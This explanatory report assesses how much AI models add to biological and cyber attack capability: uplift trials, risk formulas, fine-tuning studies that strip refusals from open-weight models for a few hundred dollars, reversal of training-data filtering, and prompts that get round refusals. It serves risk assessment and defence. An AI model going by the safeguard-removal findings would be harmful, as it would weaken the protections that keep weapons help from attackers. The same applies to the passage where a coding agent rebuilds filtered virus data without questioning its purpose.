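The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) predicts that different attackers would use the same help differently. A lone attacker mainly gains information and troubleshooting advice, but still has to do the physical work. An organised group can pool its members' skills and equipment, so the same information may take it further. Insiders can bypass some of the checks that would stop an outsider. Even a modest improvement could matter a great deal in a state programme, which can combine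 it with specialists and advanced laboratories. The review advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratory work. It recommends that trials separately measure how well people find information, plan, troubleshoot, carry out the work and recover from failure.

### Harmless tasks and fixed deadlines

Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified the DNA task. It also gave participants the DNA for the virus task instead of making them use what they had assembled. An attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and combine the steps, so the trial probably overstates the chance of success in both groups.

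Whether the trial overstates the *ratio* between the groups depends on how much models help with the missing steps. If a model multiplied success by 1.4 at each of three additional, independent steps, it would multiply success in the whole project by a further factor of about 2.7. If it didn't help with those steps, the ratio would stay the same, but the model would add fewer successes because more attempts would fail there.

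Deadlines create a similar uncertainty. With more time, Active Site's model group might have turned its lead on the individual steps into more finished projects, or the control group might have caught up. Gupta and colleagues' participants had only six hours to write a plan, so graders were allowed to give a brief bullet point a high mark for completeness if they were fairly sure the participant could have expanded it.

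Saving time can increase the number of attacks even if it doesn't change who could eventually succeed. Righetti's estimates of how soon would-be attackers give up imply that four times as many would persist long enough to finish a project if a model shortened it from a year to three months. A trial that lets everyone work until the same deadline doesn't measure this effect.

### Results that arrive late

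Righetti, one of the Active Site trial's senior authors, wrote in an essay for METR that such trials fit companies' schedules poorly. Four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running. Developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, but a four-person team worked on this trial for more than a year.

The organisers gave participants GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends fixing the model versions so that researchers know what they have tested. If Active Site had fixed the versions, its result would have been clearer, but it would have applied to models that were already out of date.

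An old trial result probably understates how much current AI adds to what people can do with the internet alone. It can still inform the next release decision, because last year's models are part of this year's baseline. If attackers can now freely use models as good as those in Active Site's trial, its model group is a better guide than its control group to what they can do without a new release. The trial is then evidence about the baseline, but it doesn't measure how much the new model would add.

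Righetti proposes regular trials, perhaps two a year, to check *benchmarks*, the standard sets of questions that developers use to test models. Developers would still run benchmarks on every model. The trials would show how far a given benchmark score translates into success in a laboratory, so that developers could interpret the scores of models released between trials.

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti compares that with an estimated $0.4 million for one leading biology benchmark and $2.9 million for another, and thinks the shortage of people who can run trials is a bigger obstacle than money. Most of the cost is fixed, so letting participants use an additional model is straightforward. Comparing two models directly would still require much larger groups if they differed only slightly. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people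 with experience of such trials. The solutions they describe include shared libraries of standard tasks, which could save each team from designing everything again.

The proposal depends on a stable relationship between benchmark scores and laboratory success. Two trials a year would provide only a few data points for estimating it. AI models already outperform experts on most of the relevant biology benchmarks, and once models approach the maximum score, a benchmark can no longer separate a somewhat better model from a much better one.

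Righetti also concedes that the plan works only if developers can reverse a release to a meaningful degree. If a trial finds that a closed model gives too much help, the developer can tighten its safeguards, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable. With an open-weight model, the trial would come too late. It would also come too late if the possible harm between trials is intolerable or the wait for the next trial is too long.

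An open-weight developer could run a trial before releasing the weights, perhaps while offering the model only through its own service. It could also use earlier trials of closed models with similar benchmark scores, which would be quicker but would rely on the same uncertain relationship between scores and laboratory success.

### From uplift to risk

Even a perfect estimate of uplift provides only part of what is needed to estimate risk. Righetti's earlier method, developed for the Centre for the Governance of AI, starts with the number of people in each group who have the means to attack. It multiplies this number by the share who try, their chance of making a virus and the chance that the virus causes an epidemic, then adds the results for all the groups. The assessor uses evidence from AI evaluations to adjust the estimated chance of making the virus, and has to judge whether other inputs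 change too.

A shortened version is enough to show what a trial contributes. Let $B$ be the annual risk without AI and $s$ the share of it that comes from people like the trial's participants. If the model multiplies their success rate by $r$ and their number of attempts by $a$, then

$$\text{added risk} = B\,s\,(a r - 1).$$

Righetti's figures give $B = 0.15\%$ a year, and about 30% of that comes from people without a biology PhD, so $s = 0.3$. For the core workflow, Hong and colleagues' combined analysis gives $r = 1.32$. If the number of attempts stays the same, $a = 1$ and the added risk is 0.15% × 0.3 × 0.32, or about 0.014 percentage points a year, which is one extra epidemic in roughly 7,000 years. The control group had no AI, so this estimates the combined effect of all the models in the trial.

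The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Values | Added risk (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimates | As above | 0.014 |
| Uplift, $r$ | 0.69 to 2.35, the 95% range | −0.014 to 0.061 |
| Attempts, $a$ | 2, Righetti's assumption for AI coaching | 0.074 |
| Risk without AI, $B$ | 0.01% to 1%, the typical range of Righetti's reviewers | 0.001 to 0.096 |

The estimate of added risk depends most on the risk without AI. Its range changes the estimate by a factor of 100, and no uplift trial can narrow it. Doubling the number of attempts makes the added risk about five times as large, and a trial can't measure a change in attempts either. Uplift would matter more if a future trial found a large effect. If success increased fivefold and the other central estimates stayed the same, the added risk would be 0.18 percentage points, more than any figure in the table.

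The calculation also assumes that the *ratio* of success rates carries over from volunteers to attackers, which is more plausible than carrying over the difference. A ratio of 1.32 would have raised the control group's 6.6% success rate by about two percentage points. Adding two points to each of Righetti's groups without PhDs would produce more than 20 times as much added risk as applying the ratio. It would also raise people with a 0.1% chance of success to about 2%, which is hard to believe because the novices in the trial, half of them studying biological subjects, gained no more than that. However, no trial has tested the ratio on people with so little chance of success.

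The Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the risk directly instead of building such a model. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe its survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The superforecasters came closest to Active Site's results. They expected 8% of the control group and 16% of the model group to finish, while the virologists expected 30% and 40%. This ranking is uncertain because the groups were small, but it is a reason not to rely on subject specialists alone when a trial is unavailable.

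The respondents also estimated the chance that people would deliberately or accidentally cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who took the follow-up survey lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together, but respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so the results alone may not explain the agreement.

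Parry and colleagues then asked respondents how they would estimate the risk of an outbreak if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of the model group succeeded and only 5% of the control group did. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift in the trial roughly doubled the estimated risk. If half the model group succeeded, the median estimate was 1.3%.

The shortened formula gives a similar answer. If 30% of the risk comes from people whose success rate rises fivefold and the rest stays the same, the total risk becomes 0.7 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2 times as large. Part of the agreement may be coincidence, because Righetti's figures cover smaller epidemics and only deliberate attacks. The respondents were also not estimating the effect of giving novices a model and changing nothing else. Such a striking trial result would be evidence that AI had become more useful to experts too,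 and the respondents may have allowed for that.

They did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the model group was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that AI benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters' near-term predictions, so these forecasts may also prove too low.

A developer can also set a pass mark without estimating the risk. Under Gupta and colleagues' *threshold exceedance framework*, a study counts as showing uplift only if it meets several criteria. The improvement over the control group must be material, and the model must give expert-level instruction. Technical specialists and experts on how attackers operate must also judge that plans written with the model's help are reliable enough. Requiring every criterion reduces false alarms but makes the framework more likely to miss real uplift.

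The thresholds for reliability come from past plots. Of 89 biological plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent, 23 led to its use, which sets the threshold for delivering a weapon at 26%. None caused 100 casualties, so Gupta and colleagues used the four that caused at least ten to set a threshold of 4% for mass casualties. The technical specialists gave the model-assisted plans an average 7% chance of delivering the weapon and a 2.6% chance of mass casualties. The experts on attackers' operations put the chances at 25% and about 20%. The framework uses the lower figures, so the plans stayed below both thresholds. With the higher figures, they would have passed the threshold for mass casualties.

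This reliability test also has no control group, so it measures the quality of the plans but not how much the model improved them. And it leaves out the number of attackers. If a model led ten times as many people to try, each with half the past plotters' chance of success, the model would stay below the threshold even though the expected number of successes rose fivefold.

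## How much could attackers gain by fine-tuning a model, and at what cost?

Participants in an uplift trial use a model as the researchers supply it, but attackers who download an open-weight model can change it first. Fine-tuning studies estimate how much attackers would gain by doing so.

These studies estimate the cost of removing safeguards and the cost of adding dangerous ability. For downloaded weights, removing safeguards mostly means stopping the model from refusing. Adding dangerous ability means either teaching the model something new or restoring knowledge that the developer left out of its training. Removing refusals gives an attacker only what the model can already do, so how much the attacker gains depends on how capable the model is.

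Fine-tuning is also cheap. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* cites a case in which less than $200 of training cut a 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to about 1%. Researchers tried the same with Kimi K2.5, a much stronger model from Moonshot, in an evaluation submitted in April 2026. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that they spent less than $500 on computing. *Automated draft from LLL* adds that the work took about ten hours and that refusals fell from 100% to 5% while the model kept its core capabilities. The researchers had found those capabilities similar to GPT 5.2's and Claude Opus 4.5's on dual-use tasks, so for less than $500 they had a model that was roughly as capable on those tasks as two leading closed models and rarely refused.

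How much an attacker gains from fine-tuning also depends on how well the model's refusals worked before. CTC Sentinel describes a pilot in which Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models for help with terrorist activities. The models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose, and with 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. Two versions with their safety training removed complied with 89% and 100%. Removing safety training therefore helps an attacker who is willing to lie less than it helps one who states the purpose openly.

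### What an attacker pays for

Published prices for fine-tuning usually cover only the computing. An attacker also needs training data, the expertise and time to fine-tune the model, and hardware to run it afterwards.

Removing a model's refusals requires little spending on data, because the model already has the knowledge. Adding a dangerous skill is harder, because someone has to collect examples of it, and those may be scarce or secret. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices. The public archive of protein structures it learned from took decades to build and cost about $12 billion. Anyone can now use that archive for free, but an attacker who needs data that isn't public can't replace it with cheap computing.

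Some attackers lack the time or expertise to fine-tune a model even when they can afford the computing. For example, a criminal group that moves on from a target after a week has no use for a training project that takes months.

### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker with strong technical skills, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure computing budget (at least $1 million). Few of the attackers profiled earlier have that much, so the study is meant to estimate something close to the upper limit of what attackers could do.

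Wallace and colleagues assumed that even this attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Building one depends more on skill than on money. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million processor-hours on Nvidia H100s. At a rental price of $4 per processor-hour, that comes to about $8.4 million, also a seven-figure sum.

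The researchers trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and its scores on general tests held up. Using OpenAI's training system, they also trained one version further for biology and another for hacking, to see whether either would reach the "High" level in OpenAI's safety policy. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. They compared the biology version with models attackers could already use: three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High.

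| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the open rivals | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge known mainly to specialists | Level with Kimi K2 | One point higher |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Lower |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three | Lower |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Significantly better | Lower |

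In four more tests by SecureBio, the fine-tuned model did about as well on average as o3 and three to five points better than R1 with web browsing. SecureBio finished testing before Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out. OpenAI added both to its own comparison partway through and found them competitive with the fine-tuned model. If OpenAI had published its model's weights slightly earlier, the model would have looked like a larger advance.

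Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a web browser. The version OpenAI planned to release scored zero on the long-answer questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the researchers' estimate of an expert's score. The fine-tuned version still scored below the experts at finding errors in protocols, even after training on data made for that purpose.

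Fine-tuning barely improved the model's hacking ability. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions, and its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. In five simulated networks, no model they tested completed an attack without hints. Removing refusals and adding browsing, the two changes that mattered in biology, made little difference here because the original model had never refused these tasks and browsing rarely helped. Most failures came from general problems, such as mismanaging time or abandoning a promising approach.

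Repeated attempts would have helped an attacker more than the extra training did. The researchers estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges with 367 tries at each. Making that many attempts is practical mainly for well-resourced attackers searching published code for flaws.

The study found that fine-tuning added little to gpt-oss's hacking abilities. It compared gpt-oss only with o3 on hacking, so it doesn't show how gpt-oss compares with existing open-weight models.

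Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing what was already available, which helped OpenAI decide to release the model. They warned that the measurements were noisy and urged developers to consider absolute risk, since small increases can accumulate over successive open-weight releases. Open-weight models have improved much since then, so the study's method is now more useful than its scores.

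### Fine-tuning the rivals too

OpenAI compared its fine-tuned model with rivals it had not fine-tuned. It didn't have the capacity to train every rival, but on one test it used special prompts to get around the rivals' refusals. It also tested a commercial search product that seemed to be built on R1, to see how much browsing might add.

Some invented scores show how this affects the result.

| | As released | After an attacker's fine-tuning |
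|---|---|---|
| New model | 50 | 60 |
| Best existing open-weight model | 56 | 62 |

By OpenAI's method, the release would add four points, the difference between 60 and 56. But an attacker with the money and skill to fine-tune the new model could fine-tune the existing one instead and reach 62, so the release adds nothing for that attacker.

A fair comparison therefore gives the same attacker both options. Let $N$ be the score a particular attacker could get from the new model, and $R$ the best score the same attacker could get from any existing model, after any modification they can manage. The release adds

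$$\max(0,\; N - R).$$

If the assessor doesn't fine-tune the rival models, $R$ is too low and the release looks more dangerous than it is. This bias makes OpenAI's finding of only a small difference in biology more convincing, because the comparison would have exaggerated any difference. But a regulator who used the same comparison to block a release might block one that added nothing to what attackers could already do.

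OpenAI could instead have underestimated what the release adds if it also fell well short of what attackers could do with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues list reasons why it might have: their training dataset was fairly small, their software for running the model as an agent was simple, and they didn't try restoring the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. If attackers could bring the new model in the example to 66 and the rival only to 62, the release would add four points after all. OpenAI's estimate is too high only if it missed more of the rivals' potential than of its own model's, which is likely because it put far more work into its own.

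In biology, by contrast, the comparison with o3 probably understates what the release added. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, and attackers could probably get less from the public version.

Scores also leave out the cost of running each model. OpenAI built gpt-oss-120b to run on a single 80-gigabyte processor, and the smaller gpt-oss model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters. For a group that can run only the smaller models, $R$ should exclude Kimi K2, and a release small enough for the group to run could be a large gain even if it only equals Kimi K2's score. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ease of use could matter in this way but didn't measure it.

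The missing tests also leave the absolute risk uncertain. Wallace and colleagues say they underestimated what the rival models could do in the worst case. If fine-tuning would have made those models much more dangerous, the release added less to attackers' capabilities than OpenAI measured, but those capabilities were already greater than anyone had shown.

The American company Thinking Machines made a similar comparison before publishing Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model, in July 2026. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes training versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and then testing them on weapons and hacking tasks. These versions remained comparable to existing open-weight models, and the company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk. The paper doesn't describe any training to make Inkling better at those tasks, so the result mainly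 concerns the removal of safeguards. It also doesn't specify whether the other models' refusals had been removed. If they hadn't, Inkling would look more dangerous by comparison, as gpt-oss did.

### What outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its fine-tuning method before the release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. Of the 17 that came from METR, OpenAI counts nine as adopted, while METR lists eight as adopted and one as partly addressed in its table.

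The review improved the study. METR focused on the test in which models find errors in published protocols. o3 had already beaten the expert standard on OpenAI's three other biology tests, so this one might determine whether a model counted as High. An early version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. OpenAI also added training data aimed at the same skill.

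METR could not determine how close the fine-tuned model had come to High. It asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't disclose them or the reasoning behind them. Readers can compare the fine-tuned model with competing models, but they have to trust OpenAI's judgement that the model was below High.

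METR did the review under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account of it before publication. Recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days. METR didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, or what might happen if someone with more resources than the assumed attacker retrained the model.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Developers can try to make it expensive for attackers to add dangerous abilities to a model by removing the relevant material from its data before training. Moonshot did this with cyberattack material for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but most of the published research on this method is about biology.

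In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some of them without documents related to biological threats. Filtering out those documents took less than 1% of the computing used for training. On one version of a test about biological threats, the filtered models scored no better than guessing. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

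The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had removed. An attacker can usually undo safeguards added after training within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning, or about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words).

That improvement is large in steps but small in dollars. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate that a single run of that length takes about ten hours on one Nvidia H200 processor and costs about $50. They estimate that an attacker could reverse the filtering for less than $100 if a suitable dataset were available.

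Filtering also fails when the attacker supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models passages that contained the answers, the models could use them. They note that this gives an attacker little when the passages are easy to find, because a person could search for them without the model. A model could still help someone who has the right paper but can't understand it.

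Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested data filtering on protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences much as chatbots learn patterns in text. Developers usually publish the weights of these models. The researchers trained models with up to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Removing viral proteins made the models worse at predicting them and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect was greater in larger models.

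Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest models, the computing cost $47 to $79 on the measure that was most expensive to recover. The tests measured how well the models predict properties of proteins, and nobody has established how such scores relate to the ability to cause harm.

Recovery did take more computing in larger models, so filtering could be more useful for much larger ones. Going from 150 million to 650 million parameters, a little over four times as many, raised the computing needed about twelvefold. A similar proportional increase, to 3 billion parameters, raised it only three to six times. Because the pattern is so irregular and each model had only one training run, nobody can predict how much computing recovery would take in a model with a trillion parameters.

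Maiwald and colleagues didn't count the cost of finding the missing proteins, since most of the data is public. But their models needed examples from a particular family of viruses to predict that family well, and examples from other families helped little. If the same is true of future models, restricting access to new datasets on dangerous viruses could raise attackers' costs more than filtering does.

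Filtering has also sometimes had no visible effect. OpenAI filtered out hazardous biology text and cut several biology datasets by about half when training gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut, and found that gpt-oss was no worse at biology. They suggest that attackers might likewise gain little by adding the data back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the mixed results that filtering is more durable when it covers a whole field of science than when it covers a niche topic. Developers rarely publish how much they removed, so it is hard to be more exact. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* argues for combining filtering with other safeguards.

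### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer can also train a finished model so that later changes are less likely to restore dangerous behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a leading technique that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful requests. It stopped models from using dangerous passages that the user supplied, which filtering could not do. But fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text soon undid it, so a company adapting the model for ordinary work could remove the protection by accident. This fine-tuning did not undo the protection from filtering. Combining the two methods gave better protection against several attacks, although no defence worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the dangerous information.

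*A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences against malicious fine-tuning erode if the training continues. Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this too much trouble for attackers.

It is hard to judge how much a given defence hinders attackers, because researchers have tested their methods against different attacks and measured success differently. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. For a release decision, the most useful result would be how much money a competent attacker would have to spend to get past the defence. If a developer reports only that a model resisted one attack for a certain number of steps, the assessor has to guess that amount.

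### Cheaper computing and coding agents

The price of computing has fallen quickly. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2, which cost about $1 million in 2021, might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. If fine-tuning became cheaper at the same rate, an attack that cost $1 million in 2025 would cost $50,000 in 2030. Very few of the European terrorist plots discussed earlier cost more than that.

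Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software on their own, reduce the expertise needed to fine-tune a model. Kamile Lukosiute, who had worked as an AI engineer but had no experience in biology, tested this in March 2026 with Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences. Its developers had filtered the training data to exclude viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Lukosiute partly reversed the filtering in one weekend for about $760, with Anthropic's Claude Code doing most of the work.

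An earlier team led by James Black, a biologist and another co-author, had taken several weeks to do something similar. That team had withheld its dataset, but Claude Code assembled a comparable one from public sources. Claude Code's responses contained no refusals or questions about the purpose of the work.

The comparison exaggerates how much the agent helped, because Lukosiute could use training code that other researchers published after Black's work. The modified model was clearly better at predicting the viruses it had trained on, but its improvement on other viruses could have been chance. Lukosiute stopped the training early, so a longer run might have achieved more. Righetti and colleagues think the modified model poses little danger, because other public models already do better on some of the relevant tasks.

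Even so, the case weakens any cost estimate that relies on expertise being scarce. OpenAI's imagined attacker had a strong technical background, which few biologists with harmful intentions would have had in 2025. An agent that can handle much of the engineering could let some of those biologists use the same methods, although they would still need money for computing and enough knowledge to notice when the agent made a mistake.

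### After someone publishes a modified model

The person who first modifies a model bears the cost, but if they publish the result, everyone else can download it for almost nothing. Casper and colleagues found thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. According to CTC Sentinel, versions with safeguards removed circulate on the same public sites as the originals, and people have removed the safeguards from large models within days of release.

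The people who publish these versions need not intend any harm. Some may dislike refusals, want to show that they can remove them, or need an unrestricted model for research. An assessor therefore has to estimate the chance that at least one capable person will publish a modified version. Suppose that 1,000 people could strip a new model's refusals, and that each has an independent 1% chance of doing so and sharing the result. The chance that at least one of them does is

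$$1 - 0.99^{1000},$$

or more than 99.9%. After that, the $500 it cost to strip Kimi K2.5, or even a sum a hundred times larger, would be no obstacle to later attackers.

A version with added biological ability is less likely to appear in public. If only 20 groups had the money and skill to make one, and each had the same 1% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one group would publish would be about 18%. An attacker who had spent $1 million might prefer to keep the result private.

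A legitimate company might publish a retrained model, though. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own work and then releases the new weights. Such a company could have far more specialised data than the attacker OpenAI imagined, and anyone who downloaded its model would benefit. OpenAI's study did not cover this possibility.

Later attackers still have to pay to run the model. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists eight H200 processors as one way to run a compressed version of Inkling. Maiwald and colleagues use a price of $5 an hour for each processor, so eight would cost $40 an hour. The microbiology graduate described earlier, who has less than $1,000, could afford at most 25 hours of this, or about 250 hours on a single $4-an-hour processor able to run gpt-oss-120b. A criminal group with $50,000 could afford either.

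CTC Sentinel calls the size of the largest models a logistics barrier, because the barrier lasts only until someone sells online access to a version stripped of its safeguards. Attackers would then need only an account. For an attacker with little money, $R$ therefore depends on which modified models other people have published or host cheaply. An assessor who tests what such a person could do alone, with the original weights and a small budget, will underestimate what they could do both now and after the next release.

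## How is counterfactual access judged for cyberattacks?

Almost anyone can already attempt some kind of cyberattack, whereas someone who wants to make a dangerous biological virus may be unable to do it with any tools now available. The baseline for cyberattacks is therefore mostly a matter of how much an attack costs and how long it takes. Someone who wants to break into a company's network can download free hacking tools, rent malicious software from a criminal service or buy stolen passwords. Attackers with more money can buy *exploits*, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. The most valuable exploits use *zero-day vulnerabilities*, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

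If attacks become cheaper, there may be more of them even if each is no more likely to succeed. In an invented example, a successful break-in earns a criminal $20,000 and 5% of attempts succeed, so an attempt is worth $1,000 on average. If each attempt takes $2,000 of skilled labour, the criminal won't bother. If a model can do the same work for $100, every similar company becomes worth attacking. A trial that measured only the success rate would show no uplift, because the rate is 5% with or without the model.

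Cyberattacks are also frequent enough to provide data. Within a year, a single AI company banned the 832 accounts in the study described earlier, while the bioterrorism database held 107 incidents in total. Assessors can so see changes in cyberattacks within months, but they have a harder time telling which release caused a change, because new models appear constantly and attackers rarely reveal which one they used.

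Defenders use the same models, so a release can also help them repair flaws before anyone exploits them.

### How often do others find the same flaw?

Security researchers were estimating counterfactual access long before chatbots. A government agency that discovers a zero-day vulnerability can keep it secret for its own use or report it so the maker can fix it. Secrecy is more dangerous if other people are likely to find the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* defines the *collision rate* as the share of flaws that others independently discover and disclose in a given period.

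In 2017, Ablon and a RAND colleague studied a rare collection of more than 200 zero-days. They estimated a 5.7% chance per year that someone else would find and disclose a flaw that had been kept secret, CyberScoop reported. The flaws remained unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average. A constant rate of 5.7% would imply an average of about 17 years, so the yearly figure is a poor guide to what happens over a decade.

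A rediscovery rate shows how much attackers would gain from being given a particular flaw. If an AI model finds 1,000 flaws and its developer keeps them secret, a rate of 5.7% means that other people would disclose about 57 of them within a year anyway. A leak would add the other 943, or 800 if the rate were 20%.

The higher rate is plausible. The security company Flashpoint criticised RAND's report, particularly its rediscovery data, and a later analysis of a dataset that included flaws in Chrome and Android found that 15% to 20% were discovered at least twice within a year. Part of the difference may come from which flaws were studied. People who hoard zero-days have reason to keep those they expect others to miss, while publicly reported flaws include many that were easy to find.

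Neither rate measures attackers' access directly. A count of disclosures misses attackers who find a flaw and keep quiet, which makes the rate too low. But it also includes many defenders, whose discoveries lead to repairs instead of attacks.

Attackers also don't usually need one particular flaw. If a program has ten usable flaws and others have an independent 5.7% chance of finding each one within a year, they have a 44% chance of finding at least one. At 20% per flaw, that chance is 89%. An assessor who used only the single-flaw rate would underestimate what attackers could do without the release.

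Both estimates also describe people searching without today's AI. When many people run the same model on the same code, they are likely to find some of the same flaws, so rediscovery should become more common. A better test for a new model is whether the models attackers already have can find the flaws it found.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Researchers tried to answer that question after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave only selected companies and open-source developers access to the model, through Project Glasswing, so they could fix important software before attackers had anything similar.

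*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. When given known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, it produced 181 working exploits, while the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced only two in several hundred attempts.

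The published costs of Mythos Preview's searches for software flaws are useful for estimating a baseline price. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a run that cost less than $50. But $50 greatly understates the price, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, and an attacker would have to budget for the full search. That search took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000, though it also produced several dozen other findings.

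Carlini and colleagues also describe Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. In RAND's 2017 data, the median time to develop an exploit for a known flaw was 22 days. This suggests a large gain in speed, but there was no control group, and it isn't clear how far the engineers would have got with Opus 4.6 or how many tried and got nothing.

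Researchers could answer those questions with an uplift trial if they gave the control group the best tools attackers already have and recorded the time and money each participant spent per working exploit. Such a trial should be easier to run than one in biology because an attempt takes hours instead of weeks and a computer can check whether the exploit works.

Anthropic mainly compared the new Claude model with its previous one. This showed how much Claude had improved, but not whether other companies' models could already do the same work.

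### Recognising a flaw and finding one

Within days, a competing security company, AISLE, published evidence that cheap models could already do much of the work. AISLE sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws. In tests described in Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, it gave code containing flaws from Anthropic's announcement to eight small or inexpensive models, most of them open-weight.

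All eight models, including one that cost just $0.11 per million tokens, recognised a serious flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Only gpt-oss-120b explained it fully, Kimi K2 explained part of it, and one model called the code secure. OpenAI had published gpt-oss-120b eight months before Anthropic's announcement, so the model could not have learned the answer from the announcement.

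The small models did a different task from Mythos Preview. AISLE had selected the relevant function for them and explained how it fitted into the wider system, whereas Mythos Preview started with the whole codebase and an instruction to find a flaw. The small models showed that they could recognise a flaw in code that someone had already picked out, which is only one step in the search. The Decoder's headline for its coverage of this and another reproduction study, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, therefore goes too far.

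A follow-up test shows why the other steps matter. After a reader pointed out that one model still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code, AISLE gave six models the original and repaired code, three times each. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Commenters on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a forum post about the tests, compared the original task to finding a needle in a couple of pieces of straw instead of a haystack.

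In a hypothetical codebase of 10,000 functions, ten contain a serious flaw. A model that spots every flaw but also raises false alarms on two-thirds of the sound functions would report about 6,670 problems, of which only ten would be real. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, only about one report in 11 would be real. AISLE's test probably exaggerates the false-alarm problem, because recently repaired code looks much more suspicious than ordinary code. gpt-oss-120b raised no false alarms, but three runs on one function are too few to show that it rarely does.

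However, an attacker doesn't have to read every report, because software can automatically test many suspected flaws by checking whether they crash the program, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Fort argues that the system around the model, which chooses where to look and checks the results, matters more than the model. AISLE's record supports this argument better than the tests on isolated code do. Since mid-2025, its system has used a range of models to find more than 180 flaws that outsiders confirmed, including 15 in OpenSSL, which protects much of the internet's traffic.

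A well-organised group could probably have found valuable flaws without Mythos Preview by building a system like AISLE's. A group without that expertise would have gained more from the release, because Mythos Preview needed only a simple set-up and a short instruction. AISLE's system also used closed models, including Anthropic's, so its record doesn't show what attackers could do with open-weight models alone.

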